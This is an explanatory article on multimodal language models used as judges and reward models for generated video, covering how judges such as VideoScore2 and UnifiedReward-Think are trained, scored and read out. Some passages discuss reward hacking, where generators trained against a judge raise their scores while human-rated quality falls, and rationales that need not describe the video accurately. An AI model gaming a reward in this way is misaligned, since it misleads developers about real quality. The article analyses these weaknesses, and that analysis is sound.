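# Multimodal models that critique and score generated video, and their reliability as reward models

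## What is a video judge that reasons in words?

A video judge is a multimodal language model (one that accepts images or video as well as text) that takes a prompt and one or more generated videos and assesses the videos' quality. Text-to-video generators such as OpenAI's Sora and Kuaishou's Kling produce clips far faster than people can rate them, so developers use judges as a cheap substitute for human raters. Many recent judges write a passage of text, called the rationale or chain of thought, before giving a verdict. A judge serves as a reward model when developers train another model to get higher scores from it, or keep only the outputs it scores highest.

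*VideoScore2* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) includes several verdicts from the judge of the same name. In one example, the prompt asked for a farmer planting corn with a hoe, the corn quickly maturing, and the farmer then wiping off sweat and smiling. On visual quality, which covers sharpness, smoothness and stable brightness, the judge noted moderate resolution, natural lighting and some motion blur, and gave 3 out of 5. It gave 2 for the match to the prompt because the corn never shot up and the farmer never clearly wiped off sweat or smiled. It gave 3 for physical plausibility because some hand movements were anatomically wrong. The output ended with the line "3 2 3".

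A reader can check each of these remarks against the clip, which a score of 2 alone does not allow. The remarks may still be false, and even accurate ones may be unrelated to the score that follows.

### How the model takes in a video

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that it turns into lists of numbers. To give it a video, software samples still frames from the clip, and an image encoder (a neural network trained on pictures) converts each frame into image tokens, which are also lists of numbers. The language model processes these in one sequence with the prompt and the question. *LiFT* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes this arrangement for an early judge. The model then writes its answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the frames, the question and everything already written, so a score at the end can depend on the rationale before it.

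VideoScore2 samples only two frames per second, so the model receives about 10 of the 120 frames in a five-second clip at 24 frames per second. He and colleagues argue that most physical faults last longer than half a second and so still appear in the sampled frames. When they raised the rate to eight frames per second, the judge's exact agreement with human scores fell from 44% to 40%. But they had trained it at two frames per second, so the drop may be due more to that mismatch than to any harm from extra frames.

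Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) chose the same rate for VideoReward, the reward model in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*. They found that sampling frames at a steady interval gave better judgements of motion than sampling a fixed number of frames, especially when clips differed in length. A flicker that lasts a twentieth of a second can still fall between two sampled frames, and the judge can't detect it by reasoning about the frames it has.

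### Scores, choices and training losses

A judge can score one video on a scale (pointwise judging) or choose the better of two videos (pairwise judging). People find it easier to make fine distinctions when choosing than when scoring. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators do both, and found that they could still tell apart two videos they had scored identically. Reward models trained on the choices also predicted held-out human preferences better than models trained on the scores, regardless of the amount of training data. However, a choice between two videos does not show whether either is good. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to pairwise judges in *FIRM-Video* and train their own judge to give scores.

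Reward models also differ in how they give their verdict. A discriminative reward model, such as VideoReward, maps internal features to a number through an added output layer, without writing text. A generative reward model gives its verdict as text, which may be a single digit or several hundred words ending in a digit. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Think, then Score*, describe a trade-off in which discriminative models train smoothly but tend to learn shortcuts in the data, while generative models with rationales generalise better but train less stably.

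Generative judges usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers, in this case rationales with scores. The loss for each token of the example is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. *GRADEO* (Mou, Xia and colleagues, 2025) sums this loss over the tokens of the rationale and adds one term for the score, so the score is one term among hundreds. The loss also ignores how far a wrong score is from the right one. If people gave a 5, the loss is the same whether the model put its remaining probability on 4 or on 1.

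Discriminative models commonly learn from pairs, through the Bradley-Terry loss. The model gives each video a score s, and for every pair that people have compared,

loss = −ln σ(s(winner) − s(loser)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns the difference in scores into a probability, so the difference acts as the log-odds of preference. If the video that people preferred scores 2.0 and the other scores 1.0, the human choice gets a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With the scores swapped, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. If the preferred video leads by 3.0, the loss is only 0.05. Training therefore raises the preferred video's score relative to the other's, most strongly when their order is wrong. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same loss as 2 and 1, because the loss depends only on the difference and does not tie a score to a level of quality.

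The plain loss also does not account for ties. Liu and colleagues found that it led to sizeable score gaps between many videos that annotators had called equal, and they used an extension that adds "tie" as a third outcome. At their setting, two videos with equal scores have a two-in-three chance of a tie, and each has a one-in-six chance of winning.

Many reasoning judges then go through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers. The model produces several answers to one input, and each answer receives a reward. The update makes answers with rewards above the group's average more likely and those with rewards below it less likely. If four answers earn 1.0, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is 0.4, so the update encourages the first answer, discourages the last two and has no direct effect on the second.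 If all four earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

Developers use GRPO to train judges, rewarding verdicts that match human ones. They also use it to train video generators, as Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Video Generation Models*. For generators, the group consists of several videos made from one prompt, and a judge can supply the reward.

### Measuring agreement with people

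For pairs, the usual measure is accuracy, the share of human verdicts that the judge reproduces. It can be calculated with ties, which includes the pairs that people called equal, or without them, in which case random guessing scores 50%. A judge that returns decimal scores almost never gives two videos the same number, so an evaluator who includes ties has to decide how small a difference counts as one. For VideoScore2, He and colleagues set the limit at 5% of the scale. Liu and colleagues try many limits and keep the one that yields the highest accuracy.

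Under the second rule, random scores reach 59% accuracy with ties on motion quality in VideoGen-RewardBench, the benchmark that Liu and colleagues built, compared with 50% without ties. This is probably because people called well over half of those pairs equal, so the best tie threshold for a random scorer is one that declares every pair a tie. A judge that scores 59% on this measure has therefore shown no skill, even though three-way guessing might suggest a baseline of 33%.

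For scores on a scale, exact accuracy is the share of cases where the judge and people give the same number, and relaxed accuracy also includes cases where they differ by one point. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's score and the human score. Papers also report two correlations, which range from −1 to 1 (many papers multiply them by 100). The Pearson correlation, PLCC, measures how closely the judge's scores and the human scores follow a straight line. The Spearman correlation, SRCC, uses the ranks of the scores instead, so it measures only how well the two orders agree.

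Neither correlation registers whether the judge uses the scale as people do, a property known as calibration. Take five invented videos and two invented judges:

| | People | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video 1 | 1 | 4.0 | 2 |
| Video 2 | 2 | 4.2 | 1 |
| Video 3 | 3 | 4.4 | 3 |
| Video 4 | 4 | 4.6 | 5 |
| Video 5 | 5 | 4.8 | 4 |
| SRCC | | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| PLCC | | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Mean absolute error | | 1.48 | 0.80 |

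Judge A ranks all five videos correctly, so it gets all ten pairs right, but it gives a 4 to a video that people consider worthless. Judge B gets two of the ten pairs wrong. A developer who keeps every video with a score of at least 4 would keep all five using Judge A's scores, but exactly the right two using Judge B's.

Real judges show the same split. Zhang and colleagues had experts score 250 generated videos from 1 to 5, then compared several judges' scores with the experts'. On world coherence, meaning everyday plausibility and physics, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and their own much smaller FIRM-Video-8B rank the videos about equally well, with an SRCC of 0.54 and 0.53, but their mean absolute errors are 1.27 and 0.86. Part of that gap may arise because FIRM-Video-8B was trained on about 29,000 videos scored on the same dimensions and five-point scale, whereas Gemini had only its instructions.

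### From bare scores to rationales

Earlier automatic measures compared the statistics of whole sets of videos or matched single frames against the prompt. *VideoScore* (He, Jiang and colleagues, June 2024) instead fine-tuned a multimodal model to predict the scores that twenty raters gave 33,600 generated videos on five aspects. The model gives scores but doesn't explain them. On held-out videos, its Spearman rank correlation (SRCC) with human scores was 0.77. GPT-4o, the best of the general models that the team prompted for scores, reached 0.23.

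VideoRM, from the same year, did so too. In *Boosting Text-to-Video Generative Model with MLLMs Feedback*, Wu, Huang and colleagues avoided the cost of human raters by using OpenAI's GPT-4V to produce 135,000 preference labels, a dataset they named VideoPrefer. They justified this by reporting that GPT-4V matched human choices on an existing dataset 70% of the time, about as often as qualified annotators had agreed with one another in earlier work. VideoRM builds on CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, and cannot write text.

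Judges that write short comments appeared in December 2024 with LiFT. Wang and colleagues collected about 10,000 human ratings, each with the annotator's reason, and trained a model to answer "Good", "Normal" or "Bad" with a justification. Judges with longer reasoning followed in 2025. GRADEO works through four labelled steps: it plans the assessment in an overview, describes the video, analyses it, and gives an assessment with a score. UnifiedReward-Think extended written reasoning to images and video in one model. VideoScore2 was trained on 27,168 videos with rationales that are mostly between 200 and 600 words long. By 2026, judges that reason in words had begun to merge with those that only output a number. DeScore, the model in *Think, then Score*, writes a rationale and then gets its score from an added output layer.

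### Three uses and what each requires

In 2024, He and colleagues proposed VideoScore to track the progress of video generators and to stand in for human feedback in training. Video judges can also be used for best-of-N sampling, in which a generator makes several videos for one prompt and the judge picks which to keep. A judge can be good enough for one of these uses but not for another.

Ranking generators tolerates the most judge error, because it relies on average scores. If a judge errs by about one point on each video, in random directions, its average over 400 videos will be off by only about 0.05. Averaging does not reduce errors that favour one generator. A judge that gives slow, smooth clips an extra 0.3 points will raise the average score of every generator that makes such clips, however many videos it scores.

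Selection depends on individual verdicts, so errors don't average out. The judge must rank a handful of videos for the same prompt, and these often come from the same generator and are therefore close in quality, so small mistakes change the outcome. Calibration hardly matters here, since Judge A in the table would pick the best clip every time, but it matters a great deal when a developer filters training data by a fixed cut-off or wants to know whether even the best candidate is fit to use.

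Training a generator is the hardest test of a judge because the videos change in response to the judge's scores. The generator learns to produce whatever scores highly, and its clips may come to look unlike any that the judge's developers collected ratings for. If the judge misses a fault that every generator has equally, its ranking of them is unaffected. During training, however, that fault can get worse as long as something else in the clip raises the score. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises without a matching rise in the quality it was meant to measure. A judge's agreement with people on a fixed set of videos cannot rule this out, since the set contains none of the clips that training will produce. Liu and colleagues warn that their own VideoReward can keep assigning high scores while human raters see a marked fall in quality.

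## How are these judges trained?

To train a judge that writes rationales, developers need videos, human scores, and written explanations of the scores. Raters can score a video quickly, but writing an explanation of several hundred words takes far more work, so developers usually have a stronger language model write it. They then fine-tune a smaller model on the explanations and scores, and many continue with reinforcement learning. VideoScore2 was trained with all of these steps, and He and colleagues published the prompts and rules they used.

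### Collecting videos and scores

VideoScore2 uses 2,933 prompts. Some come from VidProM, a collection of real requests to video generators, and Koala-36M, a set of captions for real videos. Others were written for the dataset to target known weaknesses of generators, including 200 that require readable text in the picture and 200 that describe several actions in a row. Each prompt was given to ten generators from a pool of more than 20. Most of the 27,168 videos in the finished dataset last between one and six seconds.

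About 10% of the training videos come from the strongest generators in the pool, such as Sora and Kling 1.6. Another 13% come from early, weak systems, and the rest from generators of intermediate quality. The training data therefore contains many obvious faults but relatively few of the small flaws that separate one good video from another.

Fifteen annotators gave each video whole-number scores from 1 to 5 for visual quality, match to the prompt and physical plausibility. They added a short comment to each score, such as "Low resolution, brightness is unstable", but this was optional for a 5. To make the scores more consistent, He and colleagues had them watch the videos for one prompt in sequence, knowing that each came from a different generator. The annotators may therefore have scored each video partly by comparing it with neighbouring clips, which a judge that sees one video at a time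 cannot do.

The team measured agreement among annotators in two trials of 30 videos each. All the annotators' scores fell within one point of each other for 93% to 97% of the videos on visual quality, but only 80% to 83% on physical plausibility. So a one-point difference is common even among trained annotators, and the team treats it leniently in the later steps of the recipe.

GRADEO's training data contains fewer videos but more ratings of each. Mou and colleagues had five annotators score 3,300 videos, which produced about 16,000 annotations, each with a written reason. The annotations covered seven dimensions, including safety and creativity. More than half of the annotators had to agree on a score, with no more than two points between the highest and the lowest. This rule makes the labels cleaner, but it presumably excludes the videos that people disagree about most, so the judge isn't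 trained on them.

### Turning comments into rationales

An annotator's comment like "brightness is unstable" is too short to teach a model how to reason. He et al. therefore gave Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, some frames from each video, the prompt, the definitions of the three dimensions, two or three worked examples and the annotator's comments, but not the annotator's scores. Claude had to analyse the video and score it. The required output was only the scores, so the rationales appear to be the reasoning Claude wrote before giving them.

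The team told Claude to use the comments but write as if it had never seen them. The rationales therefore read like direct observations of the video, even where an observation came from a person who had watched the whole clip and Claude had seen only a few frames.

Because Claude did not know the human scores, the team could compare the two. They published the differences for 4,951 videos, which have 14,853 scores between them:

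| Gap between Claude and the annotator | Scores | Share | What the team did |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,710 | 31.7% | Kept the human score |
| 1 point | 7,698 | 51.8% | Kept the human score |
| 2 points | 2,062 | 13.9% | Averaged the two scores |
| 3 points or more | 383 | 2.6% | Had Claude score the whole video again, up to three times |

After the repeated attempts, the team discarded fewer than 10% of the videos.

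Claude matched the annotator's score exactly in under a third of cases, even though it had the annotator's comments. Picking scores at random would give 20%. The comments did help Claude avoid large errors. With them, it came within one point of the reference score 84% of the time, compared with 72% when He and colleagues tested the same model without comments. Exact matches rose much less, from 29% to 32%. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different sets of videos, but it suggests that comments identify what is wrong with a video without showing how many points to deduct.

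When a judge learns from rationales written by another model, the reasoning may not match the human scores it is trained on. For 68% of these videos, Claude's reasoning led to a different score from the annotator's on at least one of the three scores, so the rationale needed adjustment. Without that adjustment, a rationale could support a score of 3 but end with the annotator's 4.

To make the rationale fit the final scores, the team sent both to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, for editing. The edits were usually light. For example, "slight blur" might become "noticeable blur". But the editing prompt included no frames from the video, so GPT-5-mini could not check how bad the blur was. The prompt even allowed it to lengthen a rationale that lacked detail. A judge trained on these texts learns to choose words that fit the score, which may not describe the video accurately.

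Averaging also affects the scores. If the annotator gave a 2 and Claude gave a 4, the final label is 3, which neither chose. This happened to about one score in seven at the first attempt. He et al. set aside 500 test videos after processing the whole dataset, so the test labels probably include some of these averages. The test set also lacks the videos on which Claude and the annotators remained furthest apart. VideoScore2's accuracy on this set therefore measures its agreement with mostly human labels, some of which Claude has probably shifted.

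Mou and colleagues gave GPT-4o the annotators' reasons, the scoring criteria and one frame each from the start, middle and end of the video, and had it write out its reasoning and a score. If its score differed from the human one, they discarded the text and had GPT-4o write another, rather than rewriting the text to fit the human score. They then checked by hand that the reasoning in the accepted texts made sense.

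A text can pass by chance when the model gets repeated attempts. A model that guesses among five scores has a 20% chance of being right each time, but a 67% chance of being right at least once in five attempts. The manual check offers some protection against this. GPT-4o also cannot see movement in three still frames, so anything it writes about jerky or unnatural motion must come from the annotators' reasons or from guesswork.

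GPT-4o wrote UnifiedReward-Think's first rationales, working from images rather than videos and without human comments. In *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe giving GPT-4o 10,000 pairs of generated images that already had preference labels. GPT-4o scored both images in each pair on several dimensions and named the better one. The team kept about 5,000 answers, all of which named the image that the label favoured. This filter removes wrong verdicts, but a random guess would also name the favoured image half the time, so some of the accepted answers may rest on poor reasoning.

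### Supervised fine-tuning as a cold start

Developers call the first round of supervised fine-tuning a cold start when reinforcement learning follows it. It is mainly meant to teach the model the form of an answer. For VideoScore2, He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open Alibaba model with about seven billion parameters, for two passes over roughly 26,700 examples. A third pass raised exact agreement with the test labels from 39.8% to 40.5%. The team kept the two-pass version because they worried that a higher score on their own test might come from overfitting, where a model fits its training data so closely that it does worse on other videos.

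Reinforcement learning then raised exact agreement to 44.4%, compared with 36.7% without the cold start. But the model trained without a cold start was better at choosing between videos in two datasets from other teams. It scored 54.5% on VideoGen-RewardBench, against 51.5% for the model with the cold start, and 54.5% against 50.6% on T2VQA-DB, a collection of human quality ratings. It did worse on two outside datasets that required a score for each video. The cold start may have mostly taught the model how to use a rating scale, which helps little in choosing the better of two videos.

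UnifiedReward-Think started from UnifiedReward, an existing reward model that gave verdicts with little or no reasoning. After the cold start on GPT-4o's image rationales, its accuracy without ties on VideoGen-RewardBench fell from 79.3% to 76.8%. The model could now write out its reasoning in the new format but had not yet learned to judge well with it.

Wang and colleagues fixed this with rejection sampling, in which a model produces answers and its developers keep only those that pass a test. They ran the model on nearly 100,000 labelled pairs, including about 15,700 pairs of generated videos. Other pairs consisted of generated images, or of written answers to questions about an image or a video. Whenever the model's verdict matched the label, they kept its rationale, and they then fine-tuned the model on the rationales they had kept. Accuracy rose to 79.7%. The model was now learning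 to explain video verdicts from its own rationales, which had been checked only for whether the final choice was right. The team saved the pairs the model got wrong for GRPO.

### Rewarding the right verdict

Supervised fine-tuning penalises a model for wording that differs from the example, even when the difference is harmless. With GRPO the model writes its own rationale and earns a reward for where it ends up. VideoScore2's reward depends on how closely the three scores match the labels. If the labels for a video are 3, 2 and 3, the rewards are as follows:

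| Judge's scores | Agreement with the labels | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 3 | All three exact | 1.0 |
| 3, 2, 4 | Two exact, one off by 1 | 0.7 |
| 3, 3, 4 | One exact, two off by 1 | 0.4 |
| 4, 3, 4 | All three off by 1 | 0.1 |
| 3, 2, 5 | At least one off by 2 or more | 0 |

An answer that gets two scores exactly right but misses the third by two or more points receives no reward, while an answer that misses all three by one point receives a small one. He and colleagues chose this rule because they consider a two-point gap on a five-point scale a serious misjudgement.

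VideoScore2's developers sampled eight answers per video, but four are enough to show how GRPO uses these rewards. Suppose they earn 1.0, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. GRPO converts each reward into an advantage, which says how much better or worse the answer did than the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

The average is 0.525 and the standard deviation is about 0.37, so the advantages are about 1.28, 0.47, −0.34 and −1.42. The update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, and its effect is stronger the further the advantage is from zero. The answer that earned 0.4 becomes less likely, even though none of its scores was far off, because the rest of the group did better on average.

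The reverse can happen when every answer in the group is poor. With rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the advantages are 0.58 for each of the first three answers and −1.73 for the last. Training then encourages the judge to repeat the first three, even though they got every score wrong, because they were less wrong than the last one.

GRPO applies each advantage to the whole answer, including the rationale. If the judge describes a video's sharpness and content accurately but scores its physical plausibility 5 instead of 3, the update discourages the accurate description along with the mistake. GRPO relies on training over thousands of answers to correct this, since accurate remarks should appear more often before correct scores than before wrong ones, provided that the judge's scores depend on its remarks.

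The method also limits how far one update can move the model. In the version that Wang and colleagues set out for UnifiedReward-Think, training maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − δ, 1 + δ) A) − βD.

Here A is the advantage, and ρ is the probability of the answer under the updated model divided by its probability under the old one. The clip function limits ρ to a narrow band around 1. If δ is 0.2 and the advantage is positive, the objective stops increasing once the answer has become 20% more likely. D measures how far the model has drifted from a fixed reference model, and β, which was 0.04 for UnifiedReward-Think, sets the penalty for drifting.

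Developers often add a small reward for using the required format. He et al. did so when they skipped the cold start. When they included the cold start, they set the format reward to zero because the fine-tuned model already followed the format. The reward would have made no difference in that case, since GRPO subtracts the average reward across answers, which cancels out a bonus that every answer receives.

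VideoScore2's reinforcement learning took about eight hours per 100 steps on four A100 graphics processors. He and colleagues report that performance peaked at around 300 steps and released results for that version. Their measurements at different points show a more mixed picture:

| Training steps | Exact agreement | PLCC |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 44.2% | 0.62 |
| 300 | 44.4% | 0.60 |
| 600 | 45.1% | 0.57 |
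| 833 | 42.8% | 0.57 |

Exact agreement fluctuates without a clear trend, but the correlation with the labels declines. With 500 test videos and three scores each, chance alone can move exact agreement by a point or more. The reward may explain the difference, because it favors scores that match or nearly match the label and doesn't directly reward putting videos in the right order. The team also used the test set to help decide when to stop training, so their reported test results are probably slightly inflated.

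### From several scores to one choice

UnifiedReward-Think chooses between two videos, so its reward is simpler. An answer earns one point for following the format and one for choosing the video labelled as better. Wang and colleagues applied GRPO to the pairs that the model had got wrong during rejection sampling, with eight answers per pair. This strongly reinforces correct answers when they are rare. For example, if all eight answers follow the format and two choose the right video, the advantages are 1.73 for those two and −0.58 for the other six.

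This stage raised accuracy from 79.7% to 80.5% on VideoGen-RewardBench and from 78.9% to 82.3% on the video part of GenAI-Bench, another set of human preferences. When the team skipped rejection sampling between the cold start and GRPO, the model reached 79.8% on VideoGen-RewardBench and 79.2% on GenAI-Bench.

Rewarding the model for the right choice does not directly reward its reasoning. To link the two, the team has the model score both videos out of ten on each of several dimensions, add up the scores and choose the video with the higher total. In one example, the prompt describes a blonde woman in a green blouse turning on a tap. The model gives the first video 5 for semantic consistency because the woman's hair is dark, 4 for temporal coherence because her movements are not smooth, and 6 for authenticity because no water is visible. The second video gets 9 on all three. The totals are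 15 and 27, so the model picks the second video.

Wang and colleagues argue that because the choice follows from the scores, a correct choice is good evidence of sound reasoning. Tying the choice to the scores does make it harder for the model to praise one video throughout and then choose the other. But training doesn't check the individual scores against the video, so the model isn't directly taught what a 5 or a 9 should mean. Totals of 26 and 27 would have earned the same reward as 15 and 27, because the label only indicates which total should be larger.

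Adding the scores also gives every dimension the same weight. A video that largely ignores its prompt could score 3, 9 and 9, for a total of 21. It would beat a video that follows the prompt but looks rougher, with 8, 6 and 6 for a total of 20, even though many users would prefer the second video.

The two kinds of reward also differ in how often a random guess would receive them. A random choice between two videos is right half the time, while random scores on three five-point scales match all three labels only once in 125 attempts on average. A perfect answer from VideoScore2 is therefore much better evidence that its scores reflect what is in the video than a correct choice between two videos would be, though GRPO also reinforces many answers that are only partly right.

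### Learning to judge from text

Labelled pairs of videos are expensive, but large collections of human preferences between written answers already exist. In *MSRL*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used these preferences to teach a model to make comparisons before showing it many images or videos. They fine-tuned InternVL3.5, a family of open multimodal models, on 40,000 text comparisons with rationales, then applied reinforcement learning to 400,000 more, using only the preference labels. They kept the parts of the model that process images unchanged during this stage.

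The next stage used 19,442 labelled comparisons that originally involved images or videos, about 5,000 of them between generated videos. The team had GPT-5 caption each image or video and gave the judge only the captions. The judge chose between the two options as before and received a reward when it agreed with the label, plus a further 0.2 for correctly naming the type of task. The team mixed in some of the earlier text comparisons so that the judge would not forget what it had learned from them.

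Captions let a model train on visual tasks without processing any frames, but they omit details. A caption will probably mention that a woman's hair is the wrong colour, but it is less likely to record a faint flicker or a slightly unnatural step. If people preferred one video because it flickered less, and neither caption mentions flicker, the judge can earn its reward only by finding some other reason to choose that video. Training on captions also still requires a preference label for each comparison.

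To train the model to work from images and video instead of captions, the team first had the caption-trained model write several rationales for each comparison and took a majority vote on the verdict. They discarded rationales that disagreed with the majority or broke the format, then kept the remaining one in which the model had the most confidence. They trained the model to produce the caption and this rationale from the images or video. Because the vote replaces a human label, the model learns any mistake that most of the rationales share. A final round of reinforcement learning used 20,038 comparisons with the images and videos themselves as input, including about 4,600 between generated videos.

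The eight-billion-parameter version picked the video that people preferred in 81.4% of pairs on GenAI-Bench and 80.1% on VideoGen-RewardBench. The team also trained a generative judge on the same visual preference data without the text stage, and it reached 68.3% and 78.2%. That judge's training also left out rationales and reinforcement learning, so the gap cannot be attributed to text and captions alone.

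Wang and colleagues removed the stages of MSRL one at a time, but they tested the results on VL-RewardBench, which covers written answers about images. Accuracy fell from 75.9% to 68.8% without the text stage and to 74.3% without the caption comparisons, so the text stage matters most on that benchmark. It is unknown how much the captions help with generated video, where they lose the most information.

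### What supervises the rationale

People label the verdicts in all of these recipes, or at least most of them. The recipes differ much more in what keeps the explanation honest:

| Judge | Source of the first rationales | Human comments on the videos | Condition for keeping a rationale | What reinforcement learning rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoScore2 | Claude 4 Sonnet, edited by GPT-5-mini | Yes | Every score within two points of the human one | Scores close to the labels |
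| GRADEO | GPT-4o | Yes | Same score as people, then a manual check | Not used |
| UnifiedReward-Think | GPT-4o, on images only | No | Same choice as the label | Right choice and format |
| MSRL | An existing text-only dataset | No | Same choice as most of the model's other attempts | Right choice, format and task type |

Human comments are the only source in the table that comes from someone who watched the video, so they can include faults that fall between the sampled frames. LiFT's justifications are short. VideoScore2 and GRADEO get longer ones by using a stronger model to expand the comments, but that model can add details that no annotator mentioned.

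When a stronger model writes the rationales without comments, its quality seems to have surprisingly little effect on the final verdicts. Wang and colleagues repeated UnifiedReward-Think's training with cold-start texts from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model they consider weaker, instead of GPT-4o. Accuracy fell from 82.3% to 81.7% on GenAI-Bench's videos and from 80.5% to 80.2% on VideoGen-RewardBench. They conclude that the model learns the form of reasoning from the cold start and learns judgement in the later stages. The experiment measured only verdicts, so a weaker teacher could still make the model's explanations less accurate.

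Checking only the verdict takes the fewest resources and works with any dataset of human preferences. It also constrains the judge's explanation the least, because a false remark isn't penalized when the verdict is right. VideoScore2 uses this method in its last stage, reinforcement learning, which no longer draws on the annotators' comments or Claude's rationales. The judge's explanations can then change in any way that keeps its scores close to the labels. GRADEO stops after supervised fine-tuning, so it is never trained on explanations of its own. *RewardVerse* (September 2026) adds guidance during reinforcement learning by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model behind VideoScore2, using a rubric, which is a written set of criteria for the judgement.

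## How does a written judgement become a reward?

To use a written judgement as a reward, developers turn it into a number with a rule called the readout. The simplest readout takes the digits the model wrote, so "3 2 3" becomes three scores, or an average of 2.67. Other readouts use the probability the model gave to each digit, or compute a number from the model's internal features. The choice matters because two readouts can rank the same pair of videos in opposite orders.

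### Why text is an awkward reward

A judge that writes whole numbers from 1 to 5 will often give two videos the same score. Adding up three such scores gives only 13 possible totals, so ties remain common. Ties are a particular problem when a generator learns through GRPO, because it learns nothing from a group of videos with equal scores, even if people would easily pick a favourite.

*Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai et al., 2026) describes the same problem for judges of generated images. A judge whose underlying estimates for two images are 3.8 and 4.2 may write a 4 for both. Rounding can also exaggerate a difference, since estimates of 3.4 and 3.6 become 3 and 4.

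Written scores also rule out a way of training generators in which developers calculate how slight changes to each pixel of the output would change the reward, then adjust the generator to raise it. This requires a reward that changes smoothly, as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible digit do. A written score stays at 4 until it jumps to another digit, so it doesn't show which slight changes would raise the reward.

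A judge is harder to train when it outputs its score as text. Supervised fine-tuning does not account for how far a wrong score is from the right one. Wang and colleagues, who built DeScore, point out that reinforcement learning with GRPO lowers the probability of a wrong digit without indicating whether the score should be higher or lower.

Suppose people gave a video a 5, and the judge's probabilities are 0.5 for a 3, 0.2 each for a 2 and a 4, and 0.05 each for a 1 and a 5. If the judge outputs a 3 and GRPO lowers the probability of that answer, the probabilities of a 2 and a 4 rise equally, and the average score stays at 3. The judge learns whether to score higher or lower only from other answers in the group that received more or less reward. VideoScore2's reward helps a little because a score one point off can receive some reward, but it gives zero to both a 3 and a 1.

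Long rationales can also make GRPO less stable. Wang and colleagues offer a proof that the random variation in GRPO's updates grows at least in proportion to the length of the answer. But the proof sums the contributions of all tokens, while their training loss averages them, so the proof may overstate the effect of length. In their training curves, accuracy did fluctuate much more under GRPO than under the Bradley-Terry loss.

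A program also has to find the score in the text, which can be difficult. *RewardVerse* reports a small test of this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B before any further training. The model's answers contained no usable score 47% of the time when it had to rate a video's visual quality with one whole number, and 53% of the time when it had to write several scores in a structured format. A cold start like VideoScore2's teaches the format, which should make such failures rare.

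### Reading the probabilities behind the score

When a judge reaches the place for the score, it gives a probability to every token it could write next, including the digits 1 to 5. Let p(s) be the probability of score s, rescaled so that the five add up to 1, and let s* be the score with the highest probability. Three readouts are then:

- written integer = s*, if the judge always writes its most likely token
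- probability-weighted mean = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + 3·p(3) + 4·p(4) + 5·p(5)
- VideoScore2's formula = s* × p(s*)

In a hypothetical example, the judge assigns video A probabilities of 0.1 for a score of 3, 0.6 for a 4 and 0.3 for a 5. For video B, the probabilities for the same scores are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4.

| Readout | Video A | Video B | Preferred video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written integer | 4 | 4 | Tie |
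| Probability-weighted mean | 4.2 | 4.3 | B |
| VideoScore2's formula | 2.4 | 2.0 | A |

The judge's probabilities for the two videos differ only in that B has a tenth of the total shifted from 4 to 5, so B should score at least as high as A. The mean puts B slightly ahead, but VideoScore2's formula puts it behind because B has a lower probability on 4, even though most of the remaining probability is on 5.

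He and colleagues describe the formula as giving smoother scores between 1 and 5, but it can give less than 1. For example, a most likely score of 1 with a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.6. It can also rank an uncertain 5 below a confident 3, because 5 × 0.5 is 2.5 while 3 × 0.9 is 2.7. The code the team released on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, performs the same multiplication, so the formula does not appear to be a misprint.

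The code also chooses the model's tokens partly at random, so the digit in the text is sometimes not the most likely one. The readout still uses the most likely digit, so a rationale can end with a 3 while the reward comes from a 4.

The formula seems to have done little harm in VideoScore2's own tests, where exact agreement was only about one point lower than with the written integers. To measure agreement, He and colleagues rounded decimal scores to the nearest whole number. Under their formula, a 4 still rounds to 4 only if its probability is at least 0.875, and a 5 still rounds to 5 only if its probability is at least 0.9. If the team used the released formula for these results, the judge must usually have put almost all the probability on one digit. That is plausible because the model first writes several hundred words about the video, which largely determine the score.

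When the judge is that certain, the formula mostly breaks ties between videos with the same written score. It does so in a strange way, because any doubt lowers the video's reward, even doubt about whether the video deserves a higher score.

On T2VQA-DB, VideoScore2's agreement with human preferences was 50.6% with the formula and 30.2% with whole numbers. He and colleagues conclude that decimals capture finer differences in quality, but the formula could look better just because it breaks ties, even if it breaks them poorly. On VideoGen-RewardBench the two figures were 51.5% and 51.2%, so almost all of the advantage comes from one dataset. The comparison also didn't include the probability-weighted mean, which uses the same probabilities without reversing the order in cases like A and B.

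Jin and colleagues provide better evidence for the mean, although their judges score images. They trained judges with reinforcement learning in two versions that differed only in how they computed the judge's own reward. One version compared the written score with the human score. The other used

reward = 1 − |mean − human score| / 4,

where 4 is the distance between the ends of the five-point scale. If people gave an image a 4, a judge with a mean of 4.2 earns 0.95 and a judge with a mean of 3.6 earns 0.90. Both would write a 4 and earn the same under the first version. The judges trained with the mean agreed with human choices more often, both under ordinary GRPO and under the team's extended method.

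The mean hides how a judge's probability is spread across the scores. A judge that splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5 gets a mean of 3, the same as a judge that puts all of it on 3. Developers also need the token probabilities to calculate the mean, and companies often withhold these for closed models.

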